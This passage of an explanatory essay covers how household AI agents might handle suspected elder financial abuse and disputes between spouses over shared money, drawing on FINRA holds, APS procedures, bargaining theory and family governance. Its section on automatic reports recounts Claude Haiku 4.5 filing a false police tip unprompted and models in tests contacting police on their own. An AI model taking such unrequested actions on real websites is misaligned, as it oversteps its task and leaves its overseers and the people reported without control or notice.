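The agent's questions matter as much as where it asks them. APS investigators get training in what to ask, and the Academy for Professional Excellence's *APS Investigations Involving Allegations of Undue Influence Trainer Manual* (2023) includes sample questions for telling consent from undue influence. The agent could ask Ruth whose idea the gift was, what the money is for, and what would happen if she said no. The last question is especially useful because "Maya would be disappointed" is an ordinary answer, while "I'd never see my grandchildren again" is a reason to find out more.

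The answers are easy to misread. Of the 213 people in the 2017 study by Lichtenberg and colleagues, 28% said that someone else had suggested the decision or come with them, and 57% named a relative, friend, carer or organisation as the main beneficiary. These answers are normal when people make gifts. Ruth's memory problems could also make her explanation vague even if nobody has pressured her, which would raise a question about her capacity rather than her freedom.

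Someone determined to influence Ruth can rehearse the answers with her. The agent can make this harder by asking in its own words and following up on details, but it shouldn't treat a fluent answer as proof that she is acting freely. It also shouldn't require a good reason. Ruth may want to give Maya $20,000 for a purpose she considers private, and a capable adult doesn't have to explain herself to her software. The agent can ask once, tell her why it is asking, and accept that she may not want to answer.

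### Comparison with past wishes

California courts consider whether a transaction departs from what the person previously intended or usually did. If Ruth has told the agent several times that she wants to treat her children equally, the agent has reason to ask about a sudden gift to only one of them.

But people are allowed to change their habits. A first gift of $20,000 will always look unusual, even when it goes to a daughter who has just lost her job. An agent that held Ruth to her old habits would be least helpful when she wanted to do something new.

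The comparison can also miss abuse. If Daniel has taken $300 a week for six years, another $300 matches the pattern. He may also have shaped the record by setting up the agent and telling it what his mother wants. The agent should therefore keep track of who expressed each wish and whether Ruth was alone at the time. A preference she stated privately, before anyone stood to gain from it, is much stronger evidence than one that Daniel relayed last week.

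### Duress signals

A duress signal is a word, code or gesture that seems normal to the person applying the pressure but warns someone else. Some burglar alarms accept a special code that appears to switch the alarm off but silently calls for help. Ruth could agree with her agent that if she calls it "dear", it should delay the payment and contact somebody she has chosen.

There seems to be no published test of duress signals in household AI agents. The closest banking example is the emergency PIN, which would let a customer alert the police from a cash machine during a robbery. When Federal Trade Commission staff studied emergency PINs in 2010, they found none in use.

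The signal could fail at home in several ways. Ruth might forget the word, or use it by accident because she calls everyone "dear". Daniel may know it if he helped her set up the agent. The agent would also have to respond convincingly enough that he didn't notice she had used it. Telling him that the payment had gone through would be a lie, and he would find out as soon as he checked his account. A short delay on all large payments would be safer, because the agent could truthfully tell everyone that this payment was waiting like any other large one.

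The signal also works only if the victim knows she is a victim. It could help Priya if Daniel stood over her and demanded that she take out a loan. But if Maya had convinced Ruth that the gift was Ruth's own idea, Ruth would see no reason to use the signal.

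## Delaying, refusing or reporting a suspicious instruction

US brokerage firms can hold a suspicious payment from an older customer's account for up to 11 weeks. No law gives an AI agent that power, but the agent can still wait two days before sending Ruth's $20,000 to Maya. A delay like this is usually worthwhile for a large gift, but it's usually a mistake when the money is for urgent rent. Reporting a family to the authorities is a much bigger step, and an agent shouldn't take it on its own.

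### How long a firm can hold a payment

The 11-week limit comes from FINRA, a not-for-profit body that writes rules for US brokerage firms and is supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission. FINRA's *2165. Financial Exploitation of Specified Adults* covers customers aged 65 or over, and younger adults whose mental or physical impairment leaves them unable to protect their own interests. If a firm reasonably believes that someone is exploiting such a customer or will try to, it may hold a withdrawal or a trade. Exploitation includes misusing a power of attorney, so a firm could hold a payment that Daniel requested under his power of attorney for Ruth.

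The first hold can last 15 business days. The firm must start an internal review immediately, and can add 10 business days if the review supports its suspicion. It can add another 30 if it has also reported the matter to a state agency or a court, for a total of 55. Agencies and courts can end the hold sooner or extend it.

The rule permits holds but doesn't require them. A firm that follows it is safe from discipline under certain other FINRA rules, but a customer can still sue.

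Many cases take longer than a few weeks. In a 2020 survey described in FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 26-02* (2026), 53% of firms said they had been unable to resolve a case within 25 business days. For cases that ran longer, 59% of firms reported an average of 51 to 100 business days. In August, FINRA (2026) asked the SEC to approve holds of up to 145 business days, or 29 weeks, when the authorities need more time. It also proposed a delay of up to 10 business days for customers of any age when a firm suspects fraud. FINRA's January draft had allowed only five days, because longer delays intrude more on customers' autonomy and can make them miss investment opportunities.

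Ruth and Daniel's joint account is at a bank, so state law would cover it rather than these rules. In 2016 NASAA, an association of state securities regulators, published a model law that lets brokers and investment advisers delay payments, and most states have since passed similar laws. Some states have separate laws for banks. A 2017 Texas law, for example, lets a bank hold a suspicious transaction for 10 business days, and for up to 30 more if investigators ask.

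UK banks have less time. Since October 2024, a payment provider with reasonable grounds to suspect fraud or dishonesty by someone other than the payer can delay a payment until the end of the fourth business day after receiving the order. It must normally tell the customer why, and it must cover any interest or charges that the delay causes. This power suits scams better than family pressure. If Maya kept pressing her mother until she agreed to a payment, but never lied to her, a bank might struggle to call that fraud or dishonesty.

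### Trusted contacts

A trusted contact is someone an account holder names in advance for the institution to call if it is worried. FINRA's Rule 4512 requires brokerage firms to make reasonable efforts to get a contact's name when a customer opens an account. A firm might ask Ruth's contact whether she is ill or whether a new "nephew" is really a relative, but the contact has no authority over the money and so can't approve a withdrawal.

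In a 2024 survey cited by FINRA, 53% of investors said they hadn't named a trusted contact, and 42% said they had. Of those without one, 81% didn't remember anyone asking them to name one, and 49% said they would be willing to. A household agent could fix much of this by asking users to name a trusted contact during setup.

Customers should also know what they are agreeing to. Commenting on the new proposals, NASAA (2026) suggested that firms explain in writing when they may call the contact. For an agent, the explanation should also cover what the agent will disclose. Ruth may be happy for it to tell a friend that a payment looks suspicious, but not to reveal her balance.

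### What happens to a report

Bank staff who suspect abuse can report it to their state's Adult Protective Services (APS). APS first decides whether it can take the case, since states differ on whom they cover. If it can, a caseworker usually visits the older person, talks to others who know the situation and looks at records. The caseworker may then arrange care or legal help, refer a possible crime to the police, or ask a court to appoint someone to manage the money. APS generally can't freeze an account just by asking, and an adult with capacity can usually decline its help.

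An average investigation takes about as long as the current 55-day hold, and some financial cases stay open for more than a year, according to a National Adult Protective Services Association comment cited by FINRA. Some brokerage firms also told FINRA that authorities never answered their requests for an update. A report is therefore a poor way to stop a payment due the same day, although it may prevent later ones.

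Some states require bank staff to report suspected financial abuse of older people. In California, this duty applies to officers and employees of financial institutions, and the institution can face a penalty of up to $1,000 if they don't report, or $5,000 if the failure is wilful.

According to McKnight's Senior Living, the federal Senior Safe Act of 2018 protects banks, credit unions, brokers, investment advisers and insurers from being sued for reporting suspected exploitation if they have trained their employees and report in good faith to the proper authorities. The Act doesn't require anyone to report, and it doesn't authorise holds.

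### Whether these measures work

The strongest evidence concerns training bank staff. BankSafe, AARP's online course for bank and credit union employees, teaches them to stop exploitation as well as report it. AARP piloted the course in 2018 with 1,816 employees from 82 institutions. The pilot covered about 500 branches in 11 states, according to Virginia Tech's *AARP BankSafe Research Report*. AARP says Virginia Tech researchers then compared trained employees with a control group over six months.

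Trained employees saved customers an average of $865 each, compared with $70 for untrained employees, and reported more than four times as many suspected cases (AARP, 2019). In total, the trained group stopped nearly $1 million from leaving older customers' accounts, while the control group stopped $54,384 (Next Avenue, *The Elder Fraud Prevention Program That Works*).

However, one customer's $500,000 made up about half of the trained group's total. The published totals and averages imply that about 1,040 employees took the course and 780 didn't. Without that customer, the trained employees' average would fall from $865 to about $380, still more than five times the control group's. So the course probably helped, but the twelvefold difference is an unreliable estimate of how much.

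The published summaries don't mention random assignment. If the institutions chose which branches to train, those branches may already have had more alert staff or richer customers. The results also don't show how many reports were mistaken or how many honest customers had to wait. AARP has since estimated that BankSafe-trained institutions have saved $400 million, but that figure is based partly on the institutions' own reports.

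There is less evidence on holds. FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 20-34* (2020) described its protections for older investors as helpful and effective, based on feedback from people who deal with the rules. In a more rigorous 2020 working paper, the finance researchers Bruce Carlin, Tarik Umar and Hanyi Yi compared states as they adopted laws that let firms delay payments. Suspected cases of elder exploitation fell after the laws took effect. But the researchers relied on cases that institutions reported, and the laws often combined holds with reporting duties and legal protection, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the holds.

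There seem to be no published trials that measure how much money trusted contacts save, or that test an AI agent that delays family payments. No one knows how much holds cost innocent customers either. FINRA lists missed investments, disrupted payments and customers moving their money elsewhere as costs, but says it can't estimate their size.

### What an AI agent or its maker may do

Only a brokerage firm can place a hold under FINRA's rule, so an AI agent can't. Someone who works for the firm in a supervisory, compliance or legal role has to make the decision.

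But a bank needs legal protection to hold a payment because the hold keeps customers from their own money. If a household agent doesn't send a payment, Ruth can still log in or visit a branch and send it herself. The agent's right to wait comes from what she agreed to when she set it up. The maker should state the delay clearly in the settings, since a customer who relied on the agent to pay her mortgage could reasonably complain if it waited without telling her.

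An agent's delay is correspondingly weak, because it won't stop Daniel from using the bank's own app.

No US or UK law appears to give an AI agent a duty to report financial abuse. California's reporting duty for bank employees doesn't cover software, and the Senior Safe Act doesn't list AI companies among the institutions it protects. But Texas and Florida require any person with reasonable cause to suspect that someone is exploiting a vulnerable adult to report it, and both states protect people who report in good faith. An employee of the agent's maker who read Ruth's conversations during a safety review might have that duty, even though the agent that flagged them didn't.

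People in England have no general duty to report suspected abuse, but anyone can raise a concern with the local council. Under the Care Act 2014, the council must make enquiries if an adult with care needs seems to be at risk of abuse, including financial abuse, and can't protect themselves because of those needs.

A maker that reports without a legal duty to do so may break its privacy promises to Ruth, and the laws that protect banks from lawsuits may not protect the maker. Makers would be unwise to build automatic reporting before legislators decide who is responsible for a mistaken report.

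### A ladder of responses

Between paying and calling the authorities, an agent has several milder options:

1. **Ask for a reason.** If Daniel requests $900 for "Mum's expenses", the agent can ask for the bill. Honest people can usually answer this in a minute.
2. **Delay the payment.** The agent tells Ruth which payment is waiting, why, and when the delay ends. Her other payments continue.
3. **Ask the owner privately.** This is most useful when someone else sent the instruction, or when Ruth's own message looks unlike her.
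4. **Get a second approval.** Ruth may have decided in advance that a friend must agree to any gift above $10,000. The friend needs this role from her explicitly, because a trusted contact has no power to approve anything.
5. **Refuse.** The agent declines and explains which rule or instruction prevents the payment.
6. **Get outside help.** This could mean the bank, a lawyer, a doctor, APS or the police, depending on the problem.

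The agent should use the mildest response that could resolve its doubt, but it doesn't have to try each response in turn. If Daniel asks for a gift that Ruth has already turned down, the agent can refuse immediately. If Ruth writes that someone in the house is hurting her, the agent should help her reach the emergency services without first asking for proof.

An agent needs stronger grounds to refuse an instruction than to delay it. When Ruth asks to give away her own money, suspicion justifies only a pause and a conversation. If she then confirms the gift and nothing else looks wrong, the agent should send it, even if it would have advised her not to. If there is strong evidence that someone is threatening her, the agent can decline to send the money and tell her that the bank can meet her in person.

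A delay also shouldn't become a refusal just because nobody ended it. FINRA's holds have a fixed expiry date, and Ruth's agent should give its delays one too. Before that date, the agent should try to reach her in more than one way. If she hasn't replied by then, it should do what she chose when she set up the delay.

### When a delay is worth its cost

An agent should delay a payment when:

*pL* > (1 − *p*)*C*

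Here *p* is the chance that the payment is abusive, *L* is the loss that a delay would avoid on average if it is, and *C* is what the delay would cost if it isn't. The left side is the expected benefit of waiting and the right side is the expected cost. Rearranging gives the chance of abuse at which the two are equal:

*p* = *C* / (*C* + *L*)

Suppose Ruth asks the agent to send $20,000 to Maya as a gift, and there is a 5% chance that Maya is exploiting her. A delay wouldn't always help, because Ruth might confirm the payment under the same pressure. If a delay would save the money half the time, *L* is $10,000. Maya doesn't need the money this week, so a two-day delay costs an innocent family a few dollars of interest and some annoyance, say $50 altogether.

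Now suppose Ruth asks the agent to pay Maya's $1,500 rent today because the landlord will start eviction proceedings tomorrow. With the same chances, *L* is only $750. But a delay could bring a late fee, court costs and perhaps the loss of Maya's home. $1,000 is probably a conservative estimate of that risk.

| | $20,000 gift | $1,500 urgent rent |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of abuse, *p* | 5% | 5% |
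| Loss avoided, *L* | $10,000 | $750 |
| Cost to an innocent family, *C* | $50 | $1,000 |
| Expected benefit of delay, *pL* | $500 | $37.50 |
| Expected cost of delay, (1 − *p*)*C* | $47.50 | $950 |
| Chance of abuse needed to justify delay | 0.5% | 57% |
| Decision | Delay | Pay |

The inputs are invented, and an agent can't measure the chance of abuse precisely, given how often alarms about families are wrong. But a rough estimate is enough here. The gift is worth delaying even if only one such gift in 150 is abusive, and the rent is worth paying on time even if the agent thinks abuse is as likely as not.

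Small changes in the cost matter more. If Maya needed the $20,000 today to avoid losing a $5,000 deposit on a house, the chance of abuse would have to exceed 33% to justify waiting. And if Ruth would pay $500 to avoid having her gifts questioned, the $500 benefit of delay would barely exceed its $475 cost. Ruth should set the length of the delay and the amount that triggers it, because only she can say how much being questioned bothers her.

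Scammers and coercive relatives invent deadlines, and an agent that always pays urgent requests would teach them to call everything urgent. The agent can often check the deadline instead, for example by asking Maya for the landlord's notice. If the notice is genuine, the agent can pay the landlord directly, so the rent is on time and nobody can spend the money on something else.

The formula leaves out harm that the delay itself does when the abuse is real. Suppose that Priya's partner has forced her to request a $1,500 transfer and will hurt her if it doesn't arrive. If *R* is the expected harm from retaliation, the condition becomes:

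*p*(*L* − *R*) > (1 − *p*)*C*

When *R* is greater than *L*, no level of suspicion justifies the delay. An agent that became more cautious as it grew more suspicious would then do the most harm to the people in the greatest danger.

### Honest families who have to wait

Both the brokerage industry and its customers worry about long holds. The American Securities Association, a trade group, supports short delays but warned FINRA against turning temporary holds into freezes that last for months, according to InvestmentNews' *American Securities Association urges tweaks to FINRA elder‑fraud proposal*. Brokers have an interest in keeping customers happy, but the Cardozo Clinic, a law school clinic that represents lower-income investors harmed by fraud, also asked FINRA for clearer standards that preserve investors' autonomy.

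Most of the damage comes from holds that are too long or too broad. FINRA's proposed changes would let a firm restrict a whole account only if legitimate payments, such as regular bills, can still go through. A household agent should be at least as careful. Doubts about $20,000 for Maya are no reason to stop Ruth's groceries or Daniel's payments to her care home. The maker could also copy the UK rule and cover late fees when its agent delays an honest payment, which would give it a financial reason to avoid needless delays.

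The wording of the message matters too. As with routine check-ins, Maya would have less reason to be offended if the agent cited a two-day wait that Ruth had set for every gift above $5,000.

### Warning the wrong person

FINRA's rule normally requires a firm to tell the trusted contact and everyone authorised on an account about a hold within two business days. It makes an exception for anyone the firm reasonably believes is involved in the exploitation. Without that exception, a firm that suspected Daniel would have to tell him about the hold.

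A household agent could make the same mistake more easily because a family may share one conversation. If it posts "I'm worried that someone is pressuring you" where Daniel can read it, he could delete the message, take his mother's phone or move the money another way. The American Bankers Association warns banks that many older people keep quiet out of shame or fear of retaliation, particularly when the offender is a relative. If retaliation seems possible, the agent should not mention its suspicion in shared messages and should let Ruth decide whether to involve anyone else. It shouldn't lie to Daniel about a delayed payment, but it doesn't have to tell him what Ruth said.

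The trusted contact may also be the abuser. Ruth would probably have named Daniel, who already has her power of attorney and a share of her account. If he misused the money, the agent would call him about its concerns. FINRA's exception helps only when the firm already suspects the contact.

Ruth would do better to name two contacts, at least one of whom has no access to her money and doesn't expect to inherit any. Neither of her children is neutral about the $20,000 gift, since Maya would receive it and Daniel might inherit less. An old friend or a cousin might know less about Ruth's finances but would have less reason to mislead the agent. Ruth should name the contacts herself, preferably without Daniel in the room, and the agent should tell her privately if anyone tries to change them.

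### Automatic reports and the false police tip

An agent that can fill in web forms can also report someone to the police. On July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, indicating that it might have information about a case when it had none. Anthropic had asked the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

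The police didn't know about the tip until Anthropic told them on October 7, almost 12 weeks later. They found it in the website's records, where it had been filtered out as spam and never reached an officer. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists sending sensitive forms on real websites as one of four kinds of unintended action, and describes the effects of the cases found so far as minimal.

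The incident is useful mainly as a warning about access and oversight. A model with a web browser sent false information to the police without anyone asking it to, and its maker took weeks to tell the police. If an agent made a similar report about Daniel, a caseworker might contact him before the company knew the report existed. We can learn little from the incident about how well a model would judge financial abuse, because Claude hadn't drawn a wrong conclusion from evidence of a crime.

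The spam filter that stopped a false tip might also stop a true one from an AI agent. If agencies receive many automated reports, they will probably filter them more aggressively. At the error rates used earlier for a household alarm, agents in a million homes would raise about 95,000 false alarms. Agencies that already take months over financial cases couldn't investigate them all.

A model may also report deliberately. O'Reilly recounts that in some of Anthropic's earlier tests, its models tried to contact the police when asked to do something that might be illegal. In a family, such a report could be disastrous even if the suspicion was reasonable. A report about Daniel can give the bank grounds to refuse his power of attorney, so a mistaken one might leave Ruth's care home fees unpaid.

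If Ruth can't recognise the abuse and Daniel controls her phone, the agent may be the only witness, and a rule that it must always wait for her permission would protect Daniel. This is a serious argument for automatic reports, but a trained person should review the case rather than leaving the model to send the form. The maker could employ such people, give them the evidence along with any innocent explanation, and let them decide whether the law requires or permits a report. Until a maker has done that, its agent should help Ruth contact APS or her bank if she wants to, and ask her before it sends anything.

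## Settling disagreements between members with equal authority

Suppose Daniel and his wife, Priya, have $12,000 to spend from their shared account. He wants to put it towards a new roof, and she wants to pay down their credit cards. Both have authority over the money, both understand the choice, and nobody is pressuring either of them. Because neither has a better right to decide, an agent needs a procedure for settling the disagreement, preferably one the couple chose before they started arguing.

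### Treating the family as one person

The agent could try to work out what is best for the family as a whole. Economists long modelled families this way, as if each had a single set of preferences that came from consensus or one dominant member. To find the best option for the family, the agent could compare the options' weighted totals, as Yang and colleagues do.

Suppose the couple score both options from 0 to 10:

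| Option | Daniel | Priya | Total | Lower score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roof | 9 | 2 | 11 | 2 |
| Credit cards | 3 | 7 | 10 | 3 |

With equal weights, the roof wins 11 to 10. If Priya's scores count for 55% and Daniel's for 45%, the cards win 5.2 to 5.15. The cards also win if the agent picks the option whose lowest score is higher.

Rescaling the scores can change the result. The agent could make each person's scores add up to 1 so that nobody gains influence by using bigger numbers. Daniel's scores would then become 0.75 and 0.25, Priya's would become 0.22 and 0.78, and the cards would win by 1.03 to 0.97.

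All of these methods are reasonable, and the scores aren't enough to determine which is right, or even whether Daniel's 9 reflects a stronger feeling than Priya's 7. Choosing the weights is no easier. Weighting by income would reduce Priya's say if she worked fewer hours to look after their daughter. Equal weights are the natural default for a couple, but the scores may still not be comparable or honestly reported.

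Yang and colleagues warn that models without a set rule for resolving conflicts may favour whoever words a request more assertively.

### Nash bargaining

In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed a different approach, which starts from what each person would get if they failed to agree. Suppose that without a deal Daniel would have $6,000 to spend as he likes and Priya would have $2,000. They would lose the other $4,000 to interest, late fees and a forfeited deposit.

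Nash's solution multiplies the two people's gains over these fallbacks and chooses the division with the largest product. If Daniel's share is *x*, the agent maximises:

(*x* − 6,000) × (12,000 − *x* − 2,000)

The product is largest when *x* is $8,000, so $8,000 goes to the roof and $4,000 to the cards. Each person then gains $2,000 over their fallback. When a dollar is worth the same to both people, the method gives each their fallback and splits the rest equally.

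Nash proved that this is the only solution that meets four conditions:

- No other division would make one person better off without making the other worse off.
- People in identical positions get identical results.
- The scale on which each person measures benefits makes no difference.
- Removing an option that the method didn't choose doesn't change the result.

The third condition fixes one problem with the weighted sum, because Daniel gains nothing by doubling all his scores. But none of the conditions requires the fallbacks to be fair. Daniel's might be better because he earns more or because he controls the login. If each had a fallback of $4,000, they would get $6,000 each. The method also rewards a spouse for making the other's fallback worse. If Daniel could reduce Priya's to nothing, his share would rise to $9,000.

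It can also penalise the person who needs the money more. Suppose the first few dollars of any gain matter most to Priya, so that her benefit grows with the square root of her gain. Her share then falls from $4,000 to $3,333, because she would rather accept a small gain than risk getting none.

Still, an agent shouldn't ignore fallbacks. If Daniel could get $6,000 without a deal, he would gain nothing by accepting an equal split. Nash bargaining is useful for judging whether a proposal is likely to last, but of little use for judging what Daniel and Priya deserve.

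### Whether it matters who receives the money

If couples acted as one person, only their total income would affect what they bought. *Do Husbands and Wives Pool Their Resources?* (Lundberg, Pollak and Wales, 1997) tested this with a British reform of the late 1970s that moved a substantial child allowance from husbands to wives. Household spending surveys showed that families began to spend more on women's and children's clothing relative to men's at about the same time. Clothing is a convenient measure because researchers can usually tell who it is for.

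However, Hotchkiss (2005), in a paper also called *Do Husbands and Wives Pool Their Resources?*, found that childless couples also began to spend relatively more on women's clothing, although the reform didn't affect them, so something else may have caused at least part of the change. Hotchkiss looked at several explanations but couldn't rule out either bargaining or pooling. A later analysis of many more goods found that mothers and children had gained at fathers' expense, with no similar shift among childless couples. The reform probably did change what families bought, though the clothing figures alone are weak evidence.

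Benefits like this one are useful for testing whether couples pool their money, but Pollak has argued that bargaining research gives unearned income too much attention, given that it is usually much smaller than wages. Potential earnings also matter, because a wife who does no paid work now might take a job if the couple separated, which would improve her fallback.

A household agent could shift the balance of authority between spouses without anyone noticing. For example, it might redirect Priya's salary to a higher-interest account in her spouse Daniel's name. The agent should get both spouses' agreement before it changes where either one's income goes.

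### Why people may misstate their wishes

An agent that combines people's preferences also gives them a reason to exaggerate. Suppose Priya wants to save $600 a month, Daniel wants to save $200, and the agent takes the average, $400. If Priya says she wants $1,000, the average becomes $600, the amount she actually wanted. If Daniel responds by asking to save nothing, the average falls to $500, and the agent has learned very little about what either of them wants.

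*Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang et al., 2020) studies the general form of this problem. In an ordinary assistance game, an AI system helps one person and learns about their goals by watching what they do. The person wants the system to learn correctly, because both are trying to achieve the same thing. With several people, the system tries to maximise a combined measure, such as the sum of everyone's benefits or the benefit of whoever is worst off. But each person still cares about their own benefit, so they may gain by misleading the system.

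In a simulation, two people each demonstrated a route across a small grid, and a robot learned from both routes before choosing its own. The second person did best by behaving honestly when the two people's preferences overlapped, but did better by taking a misleading route when they wanted entirely different things.

Finding a good lie isn't hard either. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games: Definition and Collegial Mechanisms* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020) showed that a computer can quickly calculate the most useful exaggeration against a common type of learning system. The idea is the same as in the savings example, where two people are involved. You double what you want and subtract what the other person shows, so Priya asks for 2 × $600 − $200, or $1,000.

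Better software can't completely remove the incentive to act strategically. The philosopher Allan Gibbard proved in 1973 that any procedure with three or more possible outcomes will sometimes give someone that incentive, unless a single person dictates the outcome. He later extended the proof to procedures that use chance.

One partial solution is to limit the choice to two options, such as the roof and the cards. The couple can then vote and toss a coin if they disagree, and neither gains by lying. Whoever chooses the two options can still influence the result, so both spouses should have to approve the list.

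For a single amount, such as monthly savings, the agent can use the middle of three numbers: Priya's, Daniel's and one they agreed on earlier. If Priya wants $600, Daniel wants less than $300 and the earlier number was $300, the agent saves $300. Priya can't raise that by asking for $1,000, and Daniel can't lower it by asking for nothing. This works as long as each of them has a preferred amount and likes other amounts less the further they are from it. The earlier number has a lot of influence on the result, so they should revisit it regularly.

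Fickinger, Critch and colleagues suggest that an agent learn people's preferences from choices that have consequences for the person choosing. If Priya has to spend her own money to show how much she cares about the credit cards, she has a reason not to exaggerate. In one of their examples, where three people vote on three options, a voter could gain by voting dishonestly for a third of possible preferences when only the final result mattered, but for only a ninth when the voter also had to live with their own choice. If the personal consequences matter enough, honesty is always the best strategy.

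A household agent could try this by watching how each spouse spends a personal allowance. But a richer spouse can afford to express preferences through spending more often, and the researchers note that willingness to pay is a poor guide to preferences when people have unequal wealth.

An agent should also ask about more than each person's favourite. Fickinger and colleagues proved that even when everyone behaves honestly, a system that learns only people's top choices can keep missing the best option for the group. Suppose the couple could also patch the roof for $4,000 and put $8,000 towards the cards. If this is both partners' second choice, an agent that asks only for first choices will never find it. Under one of the researchers' proposals, the system carries out a person's choice only if that person hasn't chosen it before, which encourages people to reveal their second and third choices.

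These results come from mathematical models and a small simulation, not from families. Daniel and Priya care about each other, and each probably knows when the other is exaggerating. Still, the survey *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026) calls strategic reporting the main issue in research that treats combining preferences as a game.

### How wealthy families make decisions

Families that own businesses have similar disagreements, with more people and more money involved, and many write rules in advance. A family constitution sets out the family's values and goals, who may work in the business, and how relatives make decisions and handle conflict. According to *Family Firms and Family Constitution* (Prigge and Mengers, 2023), most experts consider it morally but not legally binding, although legal scholars have begun to debate this. Families usually use a separate document,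 such as a shareholder agreement, for rules that must be legally enforceable.

Prigge and Mengers describe the constitution that the four siblings behind the German transport company Hoyer signed in 2006. It put the company's interests first and divided roles among the siblings. The brother chaired the advisory board, two sisters took turns sitting on it, and the third was responsible for the family. Every family member receives a copy of the constitution at 16.

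Families have several other tools:

- A family council meets regularly to discuss decisions and prepare younger relatives.
- Voting rules can require more than a simple majority for major decisions, such as selling the business.
- Spending thresholds let one person approve small payments but reserve large ones for the group.
- An independent trustee, who has no personal stake, decides how to use money in a trust.
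- A mediator helps relatives reach their own agreement, while an arbitrator decides for them.

*Family Constitution and Business Performance* (Arteaga and Menéndez-Requejo, 2017) reports interviews with six Spanish consultants who help families write constitutions. They said the process usually takes six to eight months, and that families already in serious conflict often never finish. They also said in-laws usually don't sign, even though spouses have considerable influence. Copying that custom would leave Priya out of an agreement about money that is partly hers.

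Many families have no formal way to break a deadlock. Family Business Magazine's *Family governance gains momentum but lacks maturity* reports that, in a survey of 291 family enterprises, nearly half had a constitution or charter and 45% had a family council, but only 20% had a formal process for resolving disputes.

### Whether family governance works

There is little evidence that these arrangements help. Arteaga and Menéndez-Requejo compared 265 Spanish family firms that had received government aid to write a constitution with 265 similar firms that hadn't written one. They report that constitutions improved performance within two years, but the difference was tiny. Median profits were 1.74% of assets for firms with a constitution and 1.71% for the others after one year, and 1.26% and 1.23% after two. By the third year, the difference was no longer statistically significant.

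Profits relative to the owners' investment differed more, with medians of 7.4% and 3.5% after two years. But a gap had already appeared in the year the firms adopted their constitutions, and the difference was also no longer significant by the third year. Firms that apply for this kind of aid may also be better organised to begin with.

Higher profits wouldn't show that relatives got on better. Prigge and Mengers found only three large studies that separate the effect of a family constitution from that of other governance tools. They conclude that research can't yet show whether constitutions help families, firms or both. It also can't show whether any benefit comes from the document or from the conversations people have while writing it. The abstract of *Avoiding the best practices trap in family business succession* describes the constitution as a practice that people assume is effective.

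Advisers often promote family governance by warning that 70% of family wealth transfers fail. *A Renewed Call for Accurate Research about Family Wealth Longevity*, by the consultant James Grubman, traced this figure mainly to a 1987 study by John Ward, which was about businesses rather than wealth. Ward looked at 200 Illinois manufacturers between 1924 and 1984. About 30% lasted through the second generation, and the 70% is the remainder. Family Business Magazine's *A critical look at 'survival' statistics* points out that the study counted a firm as surviving only if it stayed independent under the same name, so a family that sold its company at a large profit could count as a failure.

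A 2003 book by Roy Williams and Vic Preisser made the claim better known. It attributed 60% of failures to a breakdown of trust and communication, 25% to unprepared heirs and 15% to everything else. Williams and Preisser said they had studied 2,500 family businesses over 20 years, but they published few details of their methods, according to Oregon State University's *Second look*. In *Wealth 3.0*, Grubman, Jaffe and Keffeler (2022) say that the book never proved the 70% figure and that the industry has used such warnings to frighten families into restrictive plans.

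Williams also co-wrote a peer-reviewed 1997 study of 209 businesses, which found that good family relationships were the factor most closely linked to successful transitions. That finding supports talking about money, but it doesn't show how often transfers fail. A household agent shouldn't quote the 70% figure to persuade Daniel and Priya to write rules.

### Rules for an ordinary household

Thakur and Sinha (2023), in *Family governance structures in family businesses*, reviewed 52 articles and found that complexity was one of the main reasons families adopt formal governance. A couple with one shared account has much less of it, so Daniel and Priya can probably manage with a page of rules:

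1. Each of them has $300 a month to spend without explaining it. Priya also runs the grocery budget and Daniel runs the car budget.
2. Either can approve other shared spending up to $500. Anything above that needs both of them.
3. The agent keeps paying the mortgage, insurance, utilities and minimum credit card payments during any dispute. Either spouse can also spend up to $1,000 on an emergency repair.
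4. If they still disagree after two weeks, they use a tie-breaker they have already chosen.
5. They review the rules once a year, and sooner if one of them loses a job or their income changes a lot.

Giving each person separate areas of control probably prevents the most arguments, because neither has to justify every purchase. It also leaves the agent with less to decide. If Priya controls the grocery budget and chooses expensive coffee, Daniel's objection is no reason for the agent to block the order.

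If the two-approval limit is too low, both spouses will get so many requests that they start approving them without reading. The agent could show them how many of last year's payments were above $200, $500 and $1,000 before they choose a limit. It should also add up related payments, or Daniel could pay a $1,500 deposit in three instalments of $500 without asking Priya.

Requiring two approvals also favours whoever prefers to do nothing. If Daniel doesn't want to reduce the credit card debt, he only has to withhold his approval, so the couple needs a tie-breaker as well as a limit.

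A trusted friend could break the tie, but Daniel's mother or sister would be a poor choice for a dispute between him and his wife. The couple could also take turns having the final say or toss a coin, which is quick and hard to manipulate. A mediator may find a better compromise but can't force them to accept it, so they would still need a fallback.

If the spouses choose a friend to decide, they should agree on whether the friend may suggest a compromise. A friend who always splits the difference rewards extreme demands, just as the agent's averaging did. Under final-offer arbitration, each spouse submits one proposal and the friend must choose one unchanged. If Daniel asks for all $12,000 and Priya proposes $5,000 for urgent roof repairs and $7,000 for the cards, her proposal will probably win, so Daniel has a reason to ask for less.

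The agent should not break the tie itself on large decisions, even though it easily could. Its answer might depend on how each spouse phrased their argument, and its maker might earn money from one of the purchases. Family Wealth Report's *When Principals Ask AI Instead Of Their Advisors* (2026) describes an April 2026 panel of family office advisers, where speakers recommended human approval for consequential decisions and a record of which AI suggestions people accepted or rejected, and why.

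The agent would be more useful checking facts before anyone breaks the tie. If the credit cards charge 22% interest, a $12,000 balance costs $220 a month. A roofer might say that the roof will last two more years, or that water is already getting in. Daniel and Priya may find it easier to agree on a test, such as fixing the roof first only if it is leaking, than on whether to pay for the roof or the cards first.

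The review date gives the couple a set time to update rules that no longer fit their circumstances. In a German survey that Prigge and Mengers cite, 75% of business families with a constitution had changed it, usually making the first change after three or four years. A household's finances can change faster than that. If the couple misses a review, the agent should keep paying the bills under the old rules and remind them both.

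### When the couple has no rule

Many couples will start using an agent without agreeing on any of this. The agent then needs a default, and each of the obvious ones gives somebody an advantage:

| Default | Main advantage | How someone can exploit it |
|---|---|---|
| The first instruction wins | It is predictable, and a later message can't undo a decision | Send instructions early, before the other person knows there is a choice |
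| The most cautious instruction wins | It prevents many irreversible mistakes | Describe the option you dislike as risky, or veto all spending |
| Nothing happens until both agree | Neither spouse can spend the money alone | Refuse to agree when delay hurts the other person more |

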